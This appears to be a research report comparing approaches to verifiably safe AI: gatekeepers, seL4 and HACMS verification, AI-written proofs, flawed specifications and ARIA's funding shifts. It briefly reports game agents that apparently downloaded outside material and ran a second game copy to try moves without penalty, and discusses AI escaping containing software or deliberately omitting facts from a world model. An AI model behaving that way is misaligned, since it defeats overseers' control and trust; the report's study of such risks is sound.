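ARIA itself suggests that in fields such as climate and epidemiology, where causes are uncertain, verification may have to settle for consistency instead of correctness.

### Prediction, readability, auditing and soundness

Suppose an AI writes a model of the battery described earlier, using a year of records in which nothing blocked the vent. The program might be three lines long and predict every recorded temperature to within a degree. A good auditor would ask why the disturbance can never exceed 1, and might find out about the vent. But the model is sound only if no real disturbance ever exceeds that limit, which nobody can establish just by reading the program.

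The experiments provide good evidence of accurate prediction in small, deterministic games but weaker evidence for messier environments, as PoE-World's 31% suggests. That figure is not directly comparable with the error rates in the previous section, because a sound model must allow for what happens but need not predict it exactly.

A programmer can also inspect any line of these programs, but reading a whole program can take a long time. PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines, which would take more than 20 hours to read at 200 lines an hour. WorldCoder's model of the same game has fewer than 100 lines, but it wrongly predicts that the player can fly.

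Dividing a long program into simple parts doesn't always help. Courtis and colleagues required the language model to write separate rules for each type of object. In the game they studied, this version was the least accurate on steps it had not seen, because the objects affected one another in ways that were hard to assign to one type. PoE-World succeeded with many small programs, so the best structure probably depends on the environment. This matters for Russell's proposal, which relies on deriving the behaviour of the whole from the meanings of the parts.

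There is very little evidence about auditing. None of the ARC-AGI-3 systems requires a person to approve the model before the agent acts on it. An auditor would also have to check how the AI obtained its model. In an early, insecure version of Rodionov's setup, one agent appears to have downloaded outside material about its game, and another appears to have started a second copy of its game to try moves without penalty.

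None of the experiments demonstrates soundness. A program that reproduces the whole record can still mispredict the next step, as Skoutnev and colleagues, Rodionov, and Courtis and colleagues acknowledge. An agent can also get stuck on a wrong theory. In a run that Rodionov discarded because of a technical failure, the agent with a tested program took 1,008 actions on a level for which the human baseline was 61.

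These systems improve by making mistakes. When one of Twin's predictions fails, it wastes a move but can learn from the counterexample. In a power station, a failed prediction might lead to the accident that the model was supposed to prevent. Engineers could collect counterexamples in a simulator instead, but the program would then learn the simulator's rules, including any errors in them.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by level, and the game programs are probably closest to level 2, one level below models that experts have fully audited.

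### One domain or every domain

A gatekeeper needs a model only of the domain where its AI acts. Engineers can spend months on that model, interview specialists, use AI to draft the program and replace doubtful numbers with wide ranges. If stopping is safe, they could also build a runtime monitor from Twin's rule of stopping at the first wrong prediction. The evidence therefore supports cautious optimism about fields such as logistics, where AI could greatly speed up the drafting. People would still have to justify the model's limits with physical theory, measurements or deliberate caution.

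A general-purpose well-founded agent needs a model wherever it acts. The game results are more encouraging here than NET-VISA was, because the agents worked out the structure of unfamiliar worlds without a human expert. But each world was tiny, and the agents started from scratch in every game. Rodionov's runs took a median of almost four and a half hours per game. Lehmann and colleagues estimate that Tycho's run with Claude Opus 5 cost about $3,000 for all 25 games, or $120 each. A household robot could not spend hours building a model for each new appliance, so it would need to reuse and combine what it had learned.

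These game agents are not well-founded either, because the language model that writes and uses the explicit model remains opaque. Tycho did best when its agent could choose when to use the explicit model. That freedom is useful in a game, but it means an engineer can't derive the agent's behaviour from the model.

Engineers design chips and programs from written rules, so provably safe systems can start from those rules and depend less on learning a model from observation. The hard part is modelling the physical behaviour that the rules leave out. Ordinary programs rarely read the same memory cells often enough to trigger Rowhammer, so an AI that learned a model of memory from ordinary use would probably miss the effect unless it also experimented as an attacker would.

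## How much machine-checked proof can cover today

Engineers have proved complete pieces of working software correct since the 2000s. For most of that time, cost limited the method to small programs that many others depend on. The best-known example is the microkernel seL4. A microkernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program can do, so a single bug in it can cause damage anywhere on the computer.

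### The seL4 kernel

*seL4*, the developers' account of their kernel, describes 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covers about 7,500 lines of the C and is 200,000 lines long. It is written in Isabelle, a program that helps people write proofs and checks them.

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The most abstract one specifies what the kernel may do. For example, when the processor is free, the kernel may run any ready program. A more detailed description specifies that the kernel chooses by priority and then in turn. The third description is the C code, which does the same in a form that a compiler can use. The team proved that the detailed description allows everything the C code can do, and that the abstract description allows everything the detailed one does. Engineers can therefore prove many properties of the kernel from the abstract description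 alone, such as that every request to the kernel eventually finishes.

Comparing the C code with the detailed description revealed 160 bugs. Testing, early use and automatic analysis had found only 16 of them. An earlier stage of the proof led to about 500 changes in the descriptions themselves, roughly half because of faulty algorithms or design.

The proof took about 20 person-years, including nine spent on tools, libraries and other groundwork. Designing and writing the kernel took about two and a half. The team expected a similar kernel to take eight person-years in all, about twice the estimated effort for an ordinary one. A simple system call added later took a day to write and less than a person-week to verify. Another later feature changed less than 5% of the code but took a person-year to verify, because it broke assumptions that the rest of the proof relied on.

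seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains in the trusted base. The list includes about 340 lines of assembly code, 1,200 lines that start the kernel, the hardware, and any device that can write directly to memory. The proof that secrets cannot leak does not cover leaks through timing. The team originally had to trust the compiler as well, but on some processors automatic tools now check the compiled code. The Rowhammer attack described earlier would violate the assumption about hardware.

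Evidence from compilers suggests that errors do gather in the assumptions behind a proof. In 2011 the researcher John Regehr reported 325 bugs that his random testing tool had found in C compilers. Some were in CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof, but only in its unverified front end and its model of the hardware. His team used about six years of computer time testing CompCert and found no errors in its verified core of the kind they had found in every other compiler they tested.

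### The HACMS trials

DARPA, the American military's research agency, tested whether verified software could withstand professional hackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes trials on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots. The hackers had the source code, all the design documents and six weeks for each round, but no physical access. The programme assumed that the hardware was sound.

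Before the researchers changed anything, the red team took control of the quadcopter in flight. The researchers then replaced its software with about 80,000 lines of new code, and the red team failed to break in. The researchers had proved that the new code was free of memory errors and would ignore any message without valid credentials. They had also proved that it would eventually act on every valid message that reached it, though an attacker could still jam the radio.

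The next round was harder to defend against because the researchers gave the red team full control of an ordinary Linux system on each aircraft. This system ran an unverified camera program, and seL4 separated it from the aircraft's critical software. After six weeks, the red team had neither escaped from the Linux system nor disturbed the operation of either aircraft. In one test, the team attacked from inside the quadcopter during flight and destroyed the camera program, but the quadcopter kept flying normally. In a separate flight test, the safety pilot noticed no difference in how the helicopter handled.

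The researchers later added a verified monitor that overrides any command that would take the helicopter outside a permitted area. In the final demonstration, neither malware loaded by a maintenance worker nor a camera with malware already installed could make the helicopter leave that area.

This is the best practical evidence for the guaranteed safe AI idea of putting a gate around an untrusted system. The Linux system stood in for the opaque AI, and the researchers verified only the software that contained it. The evidence is limited because a failed attack by human experts is a kind of test, and a more capable attacker might succeed. The monitor's rule was also easy to state because it was a boundary on a map, which doesn't require a definition of harm.

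Fisher and colleagues concluded that engineers should limit the work of verification by writing code and proof together, because proving existing code is harder, and by verifying only the parts on which the whole system's security depends.

### How AI has changed the cost of proof

AI can take over much of the work of writing proofs, and progress has been fastest in mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and a companion system for geometry solved a fourth. Some of the solutions took up to three days. In 2025, Seed-Prover solved five of that year's six problems with the help of a geometry program.

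By 2026, a general-purpose model could do better without special training. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, which uses an off-the-shelf Anthropic model to write proofs in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. It proved all six of the 2026 Olympiad problems and 669 of 672 problems from an undergraduate competition. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include Lean proofs, and the rest may contain errors.

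For software, researchers often measure success at vericoding, in which an AI writes a program and a proof that the program meets a given specification. Tegmark hopes to use this method to replace neural networks with verified code. For example, the task might be to add two binary numbers stored as lists of bits. The specification requires the result to contain only zeros and ones and to represent the sum of the two numbers. The proof has to cover every pair of inputs.

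In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, gave nine language models thousands of such tasks, usually with five attempts at each.

| Language | Tasks solved by at least one model | Tasks solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% |
| Verus, for Rust programs | 44% | 31% |
| Lean | 27% | 18% |

The tasks were not identical across languages, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. Dafny finds much of the proof automatically and treats numbers as unlimited in size, while proofs in Verus must account for the size limits on numbers in real processors. Bursuc and colleagues suspect the models had seen much more mathematics than program verification in Lean. Most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

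Those results are already out of date for small programs. On VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks, the best first-attempt result in the original 2025 paper was 4.9%. EasyProver has since resolved all 189. On NTP4VC, a set of 600 proof tasks with industrial origins, earlier models had proved at most 3%, and EasyProver resolved 597. Resolving a statement means proving either it or its negation, so a few of these successes are proofs that a statement was false.

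EasyProver divides a proof into intermediate results and gives each to a new agent with an empty memory. The new agent can make many attempts at its part and return only the finished result, so the failures don't clutter the main agent's work. The hardest proofs used more than 300 agents. The agents could not change the theorem, and a separate program checked the final proof.

Ganguly and colleagues also built a harder test from ordinary Rust programs. Suppose a program averages two numbers by adding them and halving the sum, and stores every value in 32 bits, which can hold values up to about 4.3 billion. If both numbers are 3 billion, the average fits but the sum of 6 billion doesn't, so the program fails. A proof about the Rust program has to rule out this failure, which a proof about the mathematical average would miss. EasyProver proved 52.7% of 2,000 statements about such programs within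 30 minutes each. The rate was 67% for programs that solved easy problems and 38% for programs that solved hard problems.

Larger projects remain difficult. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write and verify 43 software projects with several modules each, adapted from real code. The best agent fully solved 27 and proved none of the specifications for the hardest ones. Many failures involved invariants that several modules had to preserve together. In these cases, the agents tried to prove each specification separately without building up shared results. Establishing invariants took 80% of the effort in the first stage of the seL4 proof, so the agents seem weakest at the work that took the human team the most effort.

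According to *PROMISE* (2026), AI systems often prove fewer than 30% of the mid-level results in projects the size of seL4. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 separate goals would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million, at one agent's average price of $12.60 per problem. The original team spent 11 person-years on the parts of the proof specific to seL4, which would cost $2.2 million at $200,000 per person-year. AI would therefore save only some of the money, and it might not finish the proof.

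Machine-checked proof is getting cheaper, however. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) presents a system that chooses which goals to attempt and how much to spend on each. It cut costs by up to 30.9% compared with the strongest alternative. One person and a group of agents also produced a verified design, from application to chip, in five weeks, which suggests that a new project planned around AI may be much cheaper than seL4 was.

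### Valid proofs of the wrong specification

A valid proof can be useless if the specification does not require what people wanted. *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out that every program satisfies a specification that requires only "true". A more realistic mistake is to require only that a program for finding the largest number in a list return a non-negative number. A program that always returns 0 meets this specification, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

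Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show in *Verified but Vacuous* that a high success rate can be misleading. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to repeat an existing method for generating verified Python programs. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs for one benchmark, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition, which is a statement of what the result must be. The verifier had checked little more about these programs than that they were well formed and would finish. Vempaty and colleagues blame the use of acceptance as a measure of success, since the method's example program had no postcondition either. The 94.7% figure is therefore weak evidence about how well AI writes specifications when asked to.

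Their own system requires every proof to refer to a separate specification, but between 11% and 15% of its verified Rust programs still failed hidden tests. If the verifier and the tests were sound, the specifications for those programs must have been incomplete.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested specification writing directly, using 581 problems from programming competitions. One of its simpler examples is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, or return −1 if the number is absent. For the number 20 in the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the correct answer is 1. A specification that requires only a position containing 20 would also accept 3. One that omits the −1 case would reject a correct program, and one that requires each number to be larger than the one before it would exclude this list.

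The researchers turned each AI-written specification into a program and ran it on correct and incorrect answers, including cases that competitors had devised to break one another's solutions. The best model wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems. Other frontier models managed 51% to 58%, and openly available ones 21% to 26%. The models often failed on problems for which they could write correct code. Another language model, when asked to judge the specifications, missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught.

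Existing code can make the problem worse. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examined specifications that language models wrote when given a description of the requirements and an incorrect program. Only about a quarter of the incorrect programs received a valid specification that matched the requirements. Specifications that wrongly let a faulty program pass usually described what the program did instead of what it should do, so a proof based on one would certify the bug.

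Reference specifications contain mistakes too. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) found 80 problems with faulty reference specifications in a Lean benchmark, 48 of them involving Lean behaviour that is easy to overlook. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 in Lean gives 0 if both are natural numbers. A specification that sets a customer's new balance to the old balance minus the withdrawal could then let someone with £3 withdraw £5 and owe nothing. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a set of successful vericoding tasks and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations from the original.

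Proof can help find some errors in specifications. In *Vero*, an agent may submit a proof that no program could meet the specifications, or that the reference program breaks them. Ye and colleagues used such proofs to find several mistakes that manual review had missed. This works well for contradictions, but a specification can be too weak without containing one, so someone still has to compare it with what people want.

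That comparison is much easier for some programs than others. A compiler's specification fits in a sentence: the compiled program must do only what the original allows. seL4's abstract specification takes about 3,000 lines, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026). Even then, seL4's developers accept that users may expect behaviour that the proved properties do not capture. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, writing and reviewing specifications will probably take a growing share of the effort.

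### Neural certificates

Some systems need a neural network as a controller because nobody can write a good enough program by hand. Engineers can sometimes prove such a controller safe with a neural certificate, a second network that assigns a number to every state of the system. A solver then has to prove three things:

- Every permitted starting state has a number no higher than some limit.
- Every unsafe state has a number above that limit.
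- From any state at or below the limit, the controller's next action never makes the number rise.

If all three hold, the number starts at or below the limit and stays there, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. If the number also falls by at least a fixed amount at each step until the system reaches a target, the system must eventually reach it.

Suppose a network controls the heating in two adjoining rooms, and x and y are the differences in °C between each room's temperature and its target. With the controller running, the differences one step later are

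next x = 0.8x + 0.1y

next y = 0.1x + 0.8y

The certificate V is the larger of the two differences, ignoring their signs. Each new difference is at most 0.8V + 0.1V = 0.9V, so V shrinks by at least 10% at every step. If both rooms start within 5 °C of their targets, neither can ever be 10 °C away.

A trained certificate may be wrong at first. Suppose the second network learns to use only the first room's value, so that V is the size of x. The solver searches for a state from which V rises and finds x = 1 and y = 5, where the next x is 1.3. Training then adds that state to the examples and adjusts the network, and the solver searches again. The guarantee comes only when the solver proves that no such state remains, so nobody needs to trust the training.

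The difficulty grows quickly with the number of quantities that describe a system. A simple solver might divide each quantity's range into 100 slices and check every combination. The two rooms need 10,000 checks. A drone that moves only in a vertical plane has six quantities (two position coordinates, its tilt and the rate at which each of these changes), so it needs a trillion checks. A drone that moves freely has twelve quantities and needs 10²⁴ checks. Better solvers can rule out large regions at once, but published demonstrations have mostly involved small systems such as pendulums and planar drones.

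Like the battery's gate, a certificate depends on equations that describe the system. If an open window changed how the rooms cool, the proof about V would no longer apply.

### Verifying a network directly

Engineers can also try to prove a property of a network's outputs without a certificate. In the most common design, each hidden unit is either on or off for a given input, and the network is a linear formula within any one pattern of on and off units. A solver could examine each pattern separately, but the number of patterns grows as quickly as the number of combinations in exact inference. Solvers can eliminate most patterns without examining them, but no known method is fast for every network.

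A well-known early success involved ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each of its neural networks has five inputs and 300 hidden units. In 2017 researchers at Stanford University proved, for example, that within a certain range of distances and speeds, the networks never report "no conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Some of the proofs took hours. Solvers have improved a lot since then, but today's language models are vastly larger and accept long texts as input.

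Faster solvers alone would not make such models verifiable, because engineers also need a precise property to prove. For an image classifier, they often prove that small changes to a picture's pixels leave the label unchanged. This proof helps against some attacks, but it doesn't show that the original label was correct. Nobody has a similarly precise definition of a harmless answer to a chemistry question.

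### Which obligations are within reach

Provably safe systems gain most from these results, since much of what Tegmark and Omohundro want to prove is about code. Engineers have already verified kernels, compilers and software that rejects messages without valid credentials. AI should make similar proofs practical for many more programs, and ARIA has since decided to focus its programme on cybersecurity. The results give much less support to the proposal's physical claims. The seL4 and HACMS teams assumed that their hardware worked correctly, but a chip that must detect every tampering attempt needs a proof about the hardware itself.

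For guaranteed safe AI, engineers could already verify the code of a gate like the battery's, and the helicopter's boundary monitor is a working example of such a gate. Neural certificates extend verification to a few small learned controllers, which could then operate without a gate. In both cases, someone still has to justify the world model, however little effort the proof takes.

Of the three approaches, well-founded AI has gained the least from machine-checked proof so far. Engineers could verify the code that updates an agent's beliefs much as they verify other software, and existing tools might bound the errors of a very small network inside the agent. But a proof about planning might depend on a network as large as the one that judges positions in AlphaGo, and the tools can't yet bound the errors of a network that size. No result described here comes close to a theorem about an agent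 that can take on any task, whether that agent is Russell's modular one or a language model behind a gate.

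## Which approach its supporters and critics judge more tractable

ARIA has had to decide which parts of guaranteed safe AI are practical enough to fund with public money. When its programme began, it said researchers had put very little effort into quantitative safety guarantees because people considered them impossible or impractical. By 2026 ARIA thought AI was making proofs much easier to produce, but it was less hopeful that countries would agree in time to put powerful AI behind a gatekeeper.

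### ARIA's changes of plan

The original programme reserved £18 million, about 30% of its budget, for machine learning. ARIA paid a few teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. ARIA then invited applications for a single £18 million grant, with a deadline of 1 October 2025, but never awarded it.

Dalrymple, who ran the programme, explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November. Over the previous year, every leading AI model had been more capable than he had expected at that point, and measurements by the non-profit METR showed the same pattern. He came to expect that general-purpose models would soon acquire many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop. Shortly before applications closed, he told colleagues that he would probably select no team. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately,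 and the chief executive agreed. The money went to the programme's tools for modelling and proof.

ARIA then dropped its second funding call for cyber-physical applications, such as electricity grids, in which software controls physical equipment. Nine teams had received money in the first phase, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA let them finish their projects and considered extensions for a few.

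ARIA had wanted this call to demonstrate a safer way of selling access to powerful AI. A grid operator, for example, would receive a verified controller and never deal directly with the AI that designed it. This reduces the risk of misuse only if the developer withholds that AI from everyone else. ARIA dropped the call because it concluded that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available" (dual-use AI is AI that people can use for both good and harm). The decision had little to do with electricity grids.

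In spring 2026, after almost three years in charge, Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser. Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, succeeded him (ARIA, *Term-limited by design*, 2026). In the thesis it published under her in May, ARIA judged that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow" had become less likely. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

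Ammann explained that choice in SoTA Letters' *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*. AI can now find security flaws that experts missed for decades, and it helps attackers about as much as defenders. Suppose a program has 200 flaws, and attackers and defenders each independently find half of them. Even if the defenders fix everything they find, the attackers still know of about 50 unfixed flaws. ARIA adds that defenders have to secure every entry point, while an attacker needs only one working sequence of flaws. A proof that the program has no memory errors would rule out all flaws of that kind, including those nobody has found.

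The cybersecurity call offered £20 million, and ARIA has since awarded £22 million to eight projects. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate red team attacks what they build. ARIA has also opened a rolling call for more teams. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice of that call, *ARIA*, lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million each and a cut-off date of 31 October 2026.

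The programme is now closer to Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal than to its own original design. Most of the new work involves proving properties of software and hardware, although the programme does not require chips to refuse unproven programs. Some of the work would also be useful to a gatekeeper, because an AI that can escape the software containing it can avoid the gate altogether.

### Easier proofs and a harder agreement

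The cancelled grant is good evidence that writing proofs is more tractable than ARIA expected in 2024, and later results support this. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* describes AI agents writing millions of lines of proof about the messaging app's compiled encryption code. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that, in another project, an AI tool verified Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500. A similar task had taken three specialists five months.

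But besides working on proofs, the grant's winner would have trained controllers that come with certificates and developed AI to help experts write world models. Dalrymple's forecast rested on a general trend in AI's ability to do software tasks. That trend is a better guide to how well AI will write proofs about code than to how well it will model a hospital, because a programmer can't check a hospital model just by running it.

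The other changes are mainly evidence about politics and timing. ARIA did not report that anyone had built a gatekeeper that failed. Even if a gatekeeper were mathematically sound and saved a grid operator money, rival companies and governments might still refuse to make gatekeepers a condition for deploying powerful AI. That condition would need nearly everyone's agreement, while a grid operator can decide on its own to buy a verified controller.

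ARIA was also short of time. Its programme directors usually serve for three years, and this programme is due to end in 2027. Dalrymple told ARIA that AI might change society sooner than he had thought, so the programme needed to have an effect sooner. He also said that results come faster in information technology than in other fields. An approach that needs ten more years could be a poor choice for ARIA even if it is tractable.

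In the November 2025 announcement, ARIA said that its conviction in the programme's vision "remains unchanged", and the statement is still on its programme page. This is believable for the tools, since the teams building them kept their contracts and objectives. The May 2026 thesis also still lists a controller with a monitor and a backup as a possible later application. But in the 2024 thesis, ARIA aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through gatekeepers, and in the 2026 thesis it plans for a world without that consensus. This is a substantial retreat from the part of the vision that was meant to reduce the risk from the most powerful systems.

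The new plan also rests on an uncertain assumption, that AI agents can do most of the modelling and proof work without anyone having to trust them blindly. ARIA accepts that how much they can contribute depends on how reliable and well aligned they are, and lists as an open question whether leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A proof checker can catch an AI that submits a false proof, but not one that deliberately leaves something out of the world model.

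### The dispute over the world model

The sharpest disagreement about guaranteed safe AI is over whether anyone can build a good enough world model. In an online discussion of Dalrymple and colleagues' 2024 paper, one critic interpreted Dalrymple's plan as requiring a readable model that predicts the world as well as the AI does. The critic thought building one by hand was "very likely to be totally unworkable", even with vast amounts of AI labour.

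The critic's example was an AI that writes software. To be useful, the gate has to distinguish safe code from code with a zero-day, a security flaw that defenders don't yet know about. Making the model more cautious doesn't help, because if it can't tell the two apart, it would block all code. A model that can tell them apart would probably need to be nearly as intelligent as the AI itself. The critic also doubted that anyone could prove much about such a model, particularly if it took too much computation to run on many inputs.

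A defender of the paper replied that the model has to predict only what matters for the specification, and only for outputs the AI might produce. Engineers can prove that a bridge will survive an earthquake of a given size without modelling the climate. They might similarly prove that an AI will never copy itself to an external computer, communicate outside a trusted channel or tamper with a particular sensor.

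The critic answered that almost anything can affect a safety variable. If a specification limits how many people in a city fall ill, the model may have to cover what they eat, whom they meet and which rumours they believe. The defender agreed that some specifications need a very clever model, but thought it could be narrow and deep. A detailed model of the human body could show whether a chemical is harmful to swallow without covering the stock market. The defender expected AI tools to make such a model plausible fairly soon. Dickson denies roughly this in a critique of biological proofs.

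Both sides seem right about the specifications they have in mind. The defender's best examples are rules about computers, where engineers can list the possible channels, while the critic's are rules about harm, where nobody can list them all. ARIA's move towards cybersecurity fits this distinction. In late 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use. Verifying a firewall requires a model of messages and permissions, whereas proving that the grid stays up requires a model of the grid.

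The critic had a milder objection to Bengio's use of many theories at once. The critic suggested that training several ordinary neural networks and comparing their answers might work about as well, and that a guardrail that had to satisfy a million theories might never allow anything. The defender replied that theories that differ on details can still agree on what matters. For a randomly chosen building, you might give any exact floor plan a probability below one in a million and still be almost certain that there is a roof. This reply works well only for actions that all the plausible theories agree are harmless, and the defender conceded that the practical benefits were speculative until someone had a concrete algorithm.

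Even the critic thought Dalrymple's plan was roughly reasonable to explore as a very ambitious project for automated researchers, provided people could safely use large amounts of AI labour. ARIA now lists whether they can as an open question.

### Supporters and sceptics of software proof

People with a financial stake in proving software correct have become much more confident that it can be done. In *Cyber Defence*, the journalist Metz quotes Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-wrote the 2024 guaranteed safe AI paper, as saying that "it is possible to do something that was not possible before". Barrett thinks the methods that recently settled open problems in mathematics will also work for software. He co-founded &Truth, a company that hopes to do in hours or days what takes human experts years.

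Inc. Russia reports that &Truth has raised $70 million. Harmonic, whose AI agent works on software and chip designs, has raised $295 million. Investors in both companies are betting on proofs about code and circuits, so their money supports provably safe systems more than gatekeepers for the physical world.

Some sceptics know the field just as well. Will Wilson, who heads the software testing company Antithesis, points out that a proof doesn't protect against hardware faults or users' mistakes. His company spent millions of dollars on formal verification, and its own tests then found further faults in the verified code. Those faults are still evidence, even though Wilson has a commercial reason to prefer testing, as Barrett has to prefer proof.

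June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on the seL4 proof and now run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that developers may get a false sense of security if AI writes the specifications too. Their warning is more credible because they sell verification. Ammann similarly writes in SoTA Letters that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

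One of her own examples shows why. The developers of Lean used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original:

decompress(compress(x)) = x, for every file x.

This specification is excellent for preventing data loss, but a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it. A buyer who wanted smaller files would need another requirement.

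### Russell's "alternative bet"

Well-founded AI has attracted far fewer public judgements of this kind. Schmidt Sciences describes Russell's project as an "alternative bet to modern deep learning", which fairly describes the case for it. Someone can support the project without thinking it more likely to succeed than deep learning. If developers never learn to make large neural networks trustworthy, a small programme that had kept working on readable agents would become extremely valuable.

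Russell's project appears to be small. Schmidt Sciences' description gives no budget and names Russell as the only fellow, though the five papers it lists have many co-authors. ARIA has £59 million and has funded 22 theory projects as well as its application teams. The theory projects overlap with Russell's interests. They include one on analysing probabilistic programs, one on the mathematics of probability and one on certifying AI agents, and a well-founded agent could use results from all three.

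Several of those papers study or use neural networks, including the one on planning in a chess network. The paper on generating programs uses diffusion, a technique in which a neural network learns to turn noise into a finished result. *Bridging RL theory and practice with the effective horizon* tries to explain when reinforcement learning succeeds, including the kind that trains deep networks. Another paper is about how little agents need to know to coordinate. Only the paper on sequential Monte Carlo works directly on inference in probabilistic programs.

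This is consistent with Russell's plan to use networks as components, and understanding how networks plan may help someone design a readable planner. It also suggests that even researchers who want an alternative to deep learning find it hard to work without it. The list contains no prototype of a general agent that a sceptic could test.

ARIA's larger budget hasn't yet produced a general gatekeeper either, and the common modelling language was still a goal in May 2026. ARIA's *Funded projects* marks at least seven of the 22 theory projects as closed, though this may just mean that their contracts ended. The difference in funding is therefore better evidence of what funders believed than of which approach would do better with equal support.

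Hardly anyone has compared the two approaches directly. Russell and Schmidt Sciences compare well-founded AI with deep learning, and the critic in the online discussion compares Dalrymple's plan with Bengio's. Barrett, Wilson, Andronick and Klein discuss only software, and ARIA judges its own programme. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Russell, come closest to a direct comparison when they ask whether a readable world model is easier to build than a readable policy, and they expect the answer to vary between domains.

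The critic's objection does bear on well-founded AI, though. If people can't build a readable model that predicts the world as well as leading AI does, they can't build a general-purpose agent that runs on one. The gatekeeper can avoid this problem by using a narrow model, but a general-purpose agent needs a broad one. The same critic was excited about research into readable theories that predict well on hard tasks, and Russell is trying to develop something similar.

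Few of these judgements come with a date or a number, but some are definite enough to check.

| Forecast or assumption | Source | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| AI will probably return to modular, well-defined systems within a decade | Russell, 2022 | It has not happened, and several years remain |
| Nobody can build a readable world model that predicts as well as the AI | Critic of Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024 | Open, since nobody has built one and ARIA has turned to narrower models |
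| Developers might not make high-risk AI openly available | ARIA's original assumption | False, in ARIA's own judgement |
| General-purpose models will soon supply many of the abilities a gatekeeper needs | Dalrymple, 2025 | Largely right so far for software proofs, unproven for models of physical systems |

### Working with existing models

Supporters of gatekeepers have a strong practical argument: companies can use a gate with the AI models they already have, whereas a well-founded general-purpose agent has to replace those models.

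The difference is modest for a single task. The nuclear test monitors could adopt NET-VISA without replacing any other software, and a factory could use a small well-founded system to schedule its machines. The difference is much larger for a general-purpose assistant. Suppose a company uses one language model for 20 kinds of work. It could put a gate around the task with the clearest specification, such as changing the settings on a pump, and leave the other 19 alone. A well-founded assistant would have to do all 20 about as well as the language model before the company would switch to it completely.

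Progress in deep learning therefore affects the two approaches differently. Better models allowed ARIA to cancel an £18 million grant, because the programme's tools can use whatever models other companies build. They also raised the standard a well-founded agent has to meet. Its developers can benefit by using language models to write programs and proofs, but they also compete with those models.

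Dalrymple wants AI companies to train their models on ARIA's open-source tools, because a trusted proof checker gives feedback that is hard to cheat. A model that writes code to pass ten tests can learn to handle just those ten cases, whereas a proof has to cover every case. He hopes models trained this way will also be better at using the tools.

The best reply on behalf of well-founded AI is that a gate is of little use where nobody can write an adequate specification. Suppose a shop owner asks an AI for advice about a dispute with a supplier. Engineers could prove that the AI won't spend her money or send her documents to anyone else, but not that its advice is sound or that it won't manipulate her into a lawsuit she will regret. A gate that let all advice through wouldn't protect her from bad advice, and one that required proof of harmlessness would block nearly everything.

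A well-founded adviser could ask a small-business owner whether she would rather keep a supplier or recover money from it, and an engineer could later inspect the beliefs behind the advice. A gate offers neither advantage. But the adviser would need knowledge of contract law, small businesses and how people respond to persuasion, all in a form engineers can read, and nobody has yet built an agent with readable knowledge nearly that broad.
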